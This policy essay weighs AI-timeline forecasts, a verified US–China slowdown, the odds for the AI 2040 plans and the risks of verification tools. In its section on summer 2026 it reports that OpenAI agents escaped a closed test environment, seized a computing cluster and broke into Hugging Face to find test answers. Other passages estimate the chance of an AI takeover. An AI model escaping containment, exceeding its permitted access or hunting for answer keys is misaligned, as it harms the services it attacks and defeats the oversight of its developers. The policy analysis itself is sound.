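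These forecasts have moved a great deal in one year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. The November change was much larger, and was published quickly with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. The group has overestimated the pace of AI progress before. By its own grading, which Hamamoto summarises, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

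Other evidence points to slower change. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. It also notes that, as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI's abilities. If the 2032 forecast is about right, a project that starts now has time for a second attempt. But if Lifland and colleagues are right, engineers are already late, and governments would have to start with whatever cruder methods they could use immediately.

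In *AI 2040*, governments do begin that way. Data centre owners declare their chips, foreign inspectors visit, and all new training stops while technicians install devices to confirm that the chips only run existing models. The pause gives engineers time to finish the better tools, but leaders have to agree to it. If engineers start from scratch and need two years, leaders must accept a pause of about two years. If engineers have already built a working version and tested it by attacking it, a few months might be enough, which is far easier for a president to defend.

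### The summer and autumn of 2026

Public debate about the speed of AI changed much faster in 2026 than verification engineering did. The OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment together and took over one of the company's computing clusters, then attacked Hugging Face and other outside services in July. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. IFP adds that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

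The employees' open letter on pacing also came out in July, and Amodei's call for a slowdown followed in September. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast.

That poll shows that a politician who slowed AI down would have some public support, but not that voters would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or choose a candidate because of the issue. So far, voters, employees and chief executives have shifted their positions, while Donald Trump, who would have to sign an agreement, has roughly kept his.

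Presidents change their minds, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) pointed out that Trump had promised to be a peacemaker and argued that an AI deal with China could define his legacy. The United States will elect a new president in November 2028. If a government waits for a willing president before it starts building verification tools, engineering could take up much of that president's term.

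### Restraint or more speed after a shock

A serious incident could make a leader want an agreement by making AI seem more dangerous. In the earlier model of an undecided leader, the leader prefers mutual restraint when they put the chance that the world is dangerous above one in three. Suppose a leader starts at 20 percent. If an incident seems three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a benign one, the estimate rises to 43 percent and the leader now favours restraint. If it seems only one and a half times as likely, because advisers describe it as an ordinary bug with a known fix, the estimate rises to 27 percent, which is still too low for the leader to favour restraint.

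The same incident also shows what AI can do to an enemy. A leader who sees a group of agents break into a well-defended company may conclude that the country needs better agents before its rival has them. In the model, the incident then makes racing alone more valuable as well as making racing together more harmful.

The political reaction to an AI incident depends heavily on who seems to be at fault. The Hugging Face agents were American and embarrassed an American company. If Chinese agents had shut down American hospitals, many members of Congress would have demanded retaliation and a faster programme. Nuclear history has examples of both acceleration and restraint. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 alarmed Americans into speeding up, while the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was followed within a year by the partial test ban.

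Leaders who want restraint after a shock will also use whatever measures are available. IFP worries that public pressure could produce badly designed or draconian ones, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres. The ban would slow research but also block other uses of new computing power. Its one practical advantage is that a rival can see whether a building exists. Governments without precise tools may have to either accept a crude limit like this or adopt a more sensible one without being able to check compliance.

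### The value of building before leaders ask

The case for building early rests on three quantities:

- *w*, the chance that leaders in both countries come to want a deal while it could still matter;
- *g*, how much having the tools ready would raise the chance that such leaders reach one;
- *h*, the chance that the deal then holds for long enough to be useful.

The product is the increase in the chance of a lasting agreement. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, it is

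0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. Changing one value at a time, over ranges that seem defensible on the evidence so far, gives an idea of how fragile that number is.

| Quantity | Value used | Possible range | Resulting increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders come to want a deal (*w*) | 0.2 | 0.05–0.5 | 1 to 10 points |
| Gain from ready tools (*g*) | 0.4 | 0.1–0.6 | 1 to 6 points |
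| The deal holds (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 | 2.4 to 5.6 points |

The least known quantity is *w*, which depends on accidents that haven't happened and on people who may not yet be in office. Leaders' current public statements are weak evidence about either. The record of treaties, some of which lasted decades, provides at least some evidence about *h*. The gain from ready tools is also very uncertain, but officials and engineers could learn something about it from exercises. Engineers can do little about *w* except prepare for it. The increase is 0.15 points if all three values are at the bottom of their ranges and 21 points if all are at the top.

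Most of the value of an early start probably comes from sudden changes of mind. Suppose half of *w* is a gradual shift, in which engineers would have time to build the tools anyway, so an early start adds only 0.1 to the chance of agreement. The other half is a shock that leaves a few months to act, and an early start then adds 0.7. The average gain is still 0.4 and the total is still 4 points, but 3.5 of them come from the shock.

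Starting early doesn't require paying for the whole system in advance. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware for the verification plan in *AI 2040* at several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. Most of that would be spent only if governments made a deal. If design, prototypes and hostile testing cost $500 million (an invented figure) and a lasting agreement were worth $12.5 billion, the spending would break even if it raised the chance of such an agreement by 4 percentage points. Anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill large numbers of people would value an agreement at far more. The calculation should not persuade someone who thinks that *w* is practically zero, or that slowing AI would do more harm than good.

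Harack and colleagues add a benefit that the formula leaves out. They expect early research to reduce the cost of verification and the security worries that come with it, which would widen the set of agreements governments could consider. A leader might then want a deal because a tolerable version had become available, so *w* would rise a little. No past arms treaty clearly shows this happening, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

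### The odds in *AI 2040*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended Plan A, in which the United States and China would make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Companies would publish nearly all their AI research but keep their customers' conversations private. Dozens of firms in many countries would catch up with the leaders.

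Five of the six people who wrote it gave odds that each of several plans will happen. Hamamoto reports these odds from the supplement comparing the plans, along with Eli Lifland's estimate of the chance that each plan would avoid a takeover by AI systems with harmful goals.

| Plan | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
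| B: sabotage China's programme and use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at close to full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

80,000 Hours gives a higher range, 5 to 20 percent, but for the broader outcome of "Plan A (or something like it)". By either estimate, the people who know the plan best think it probably won't happen. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project called the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

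These odds are for a deal, while the 4 points above are the difference between having the tools and not having them, but the two can be consistent. Suppose willing leaders would reach an agreement 60 percent of the time with ready tools and 20 percent of the time without them. If *w* is 0.2, the chance of a deal is 12 percent with the tools and 4 percent without, and both figures are within the range for Plan A. If half of all deals hold, the chance of a lasting one is 6 percent with the tools and 2 percent without, a difference of 4 points.

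Lifland estimates that replacing an all-out race with a lasting verified slowdown would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points. This suggests that a 4-point increase in the chance of agreement would reduce the overall risk by about 1.9 points. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. The estimates also cover all of Plan A, including its open research and long pause, and verification alone could not deliver all of that.

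The plan's dates already look too late. It places the agreement in 2029 because the scenario has AI research becoming fully automatic in 2030, which Kokotajlo thought somewhat late from the start. Four months after publication, the same group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, the agreement would come two years after the event it was supposed to precede.

### When an agreement breaks down

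A deal that fails may leave the world worse off than no deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that computing power would keep growing while governments held back, so if they started racing again, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. They would then have less time to notice mistakes than if the race had never stopped.

The calculation can take this into account. Let *f* be the harm from a failed deal as a fraction of the good a lasting one would do. The value of ready tools becomes

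*w* × *g* × (*h* − (1 − *h*)*f*).

If *f* is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the result falls from 4 points to the equivalent of 2. If *f* is 1, it falls to zero, because half of all deals fail and each failure cancels a success. Supporters of early building therefore need a reason to think failed deals do limited harm. One possible reason is that safety researchers would have used the extra years. Another is that verification shows both sides when cheating begins, so neither would restart the race a year behind.

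*AI 2040* proposes limiting the harm through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If the agreement collapsed, each side's new chips would be destroyed or shut down with few casualties, leaving both countries with roughly what they had before. The plan is ingenious, but it is very hard to imagine either government accepting it, because each would have to put its most valuable industrial assets where an enemy could destroy them, relying on a treaty that the plan assumes may fail.

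The blog Bayesian Investor considers the more hopeful idea that an agreement would become more stable over time, because advanced AI could help enforce it and let a rising power make binding commitments about its future conduct. But AI would be least able to enforce the agreement in the first years, when trust between the two sides would be lowest.

### What a government could start now

About a quarter of IFP's 23 recommendations to the US government concern verification. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware on which companies and non-profits could test their devices, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Defence and science agencies would fund longer-term research, and intelligence agencies would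 develop ways to monitor foreign computing without anyone's cooperation.

IFP is less certain about the danger than the AI Futures Project is. It finds empirical support for the claim that companies are rapidly automating AI research, but says the effect on the speed of progress is poorly understood. It therefore looked for measures that would cost little, or help in other ways, if the danger turns out to be small. Verification research fits that description fairly well, because a data centre that can prove what it runs could also interest a bank or hospital that wants its data kept private.

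IFP's version of pacing is narrower than a cap on training. Government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff towards serving customers or making AI safer. This would preserve more of the economic benefit than a cap would, and IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Inspection would be harder, though, because inspectors would need to know the purpose of the work as well as its size.

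IFP also recommends tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making machines, to extend the American lead and give Washington time and leverage. It wants the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures too, but Beijing may find it hard to treat that as a joint project while the export controls are getting stricter. By the time the American engineers finish their tools, the controls could have made Chinese leaders less willing to use them.

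Amodo expects the technology to arrive in stages, with each version more precise and harder to fool than the last. That makes readiness a matter of degree, and someone will be tempted to use an early version in a crisis.

### False confidence

A verification tool that works less well than leaders believe can do more harm than no tool. In the model of a fearful leader, trust is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back. If the tool's detection rate is 0.8, a trust of 0.1 is enough for the leader to hold back too. If the rate is 0.4, the leader needs a trust of 0.3. A leader with a trust of 0.2 who believes the rate is 0.8 when it is really 0.4 would therefore hold back when racing was the better choice.

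The usual reply is to test harder, and an early start helps with that. Engineers who begin now can let hostile teams attack the equipment for a year and publish what went wrong, while those who begin after a shock will have a few months and pressure from a president who wants good news. Even so, nobody can fully imitate a state that keeps its best methods of cheating secret, so officials should treat any measured detection rate as an upper limit. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that, as a further safeguard, governments should keep watching each other with satellites and spies after the inspectors arrive.

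### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Equipment that confirms a data centre runs only approved models can also help a government control what people use AI for. Cankaya's system is supposed to check whether operators use approved models for any purpose on a forbidden list. Under an arms agreement, that list might include designing biological weapons, but a government that controlled the list at home could add political organising.

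According to Hamamoto, the policy commentator Séb Krier warned the AI Futures Project that expanding state power in the name of transparency carries its own risks. The group replied that the American government already has strong powers over AI companies, through export controls and the Defense Production Act, and that openness would let the public see how officials used them. This answers the objection that the plan creates the power, but it doesn't deal with a country like China, which would be one of the two parties to the agreement. Officials there could see into the companies, but the public couldn't see into the government.

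Designers can reduce the danger by making equipment less capable. A device that only measures whether a cluster is training large models is a poor tool for censorship because it never examines what users ask. But governments would have to replace it when the rule changed, while a more flexible system could stay in use, and it isn't obvious whether adaptability or protection against misuse should matter more. IFP says that policies should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, which would favour narrow devices at least until the law limits what officials may do with the records.

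Having no verification tools is also risky. Kokotajlo fears that an unrestrained race would leave one to three companies in control of an army of AI workers whose values were chosen in private. If that is the likely alternative, some concentration of power in an inspectorate might be the smaller danger. The comparison depends on how probable each outcome is, and the people who make it usually already have a strong view on whether to fear companies or governments more.

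### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that binding agreements are the right place to start. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) proposes that the two countries pursue "AI safety in parallel". Each would make its own systems safer because it considered this essential to its own security, whatever the other did.

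The two governments would still talk. They could warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, provided the methods did much more for safety than for capability. Sheehan, for example, would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. China could offer its experience of writing and enforcing detailed AI rules.

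The talks would give each side some evidence about the other without inspectors. If Chinese officials said they took a risk seriously, the Americans could not take their word for it, but a few hours of technical questions would often reveal whether they had thought about the problem and built anything to deal with it. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from its intentions. The talks couldn't reveal a secret training run, though they might correct the assumption that the other side is ignoring safety altogether.

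This approach handles some dangers better than others. A country already has a strong reason to stop its own agents from breaking into its own companies, so it doesn't need a promise from a rival before acting. Precautions that delay progress by months are harder to secure. A government that fears falling behind will skip them unless it knows its rival is also slowing down, and it can't learn that from a conversation about testing methods.

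Sheehan would also refuse to let China trade safety measures for looser export controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession from Beijing would not produce real safety work. This argument is persuasive for research, which requires people who want to solve the problem, but less so for a limit on training runs, where an inspector can confirm that a reluctant government has complied. Like Amodei, Sheehan would be withholding looser controls that might persuade Beijing to accept a verified limit.

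Kokotajlo has moved closer to Sheehan's order of events. In *AI 2040*, international coordination comes before serious American regulation. By the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods, so he expects that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would slow China too. To the extent that he is right, Washington could take a first step without verification tools. It would need them later, once Chinese firms had caught up and could advance on their own.

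Sheehan accepts that working in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and says that in that case "we will need to adapt quickly". The speed of that adaptation would depend on what engineers had already built.
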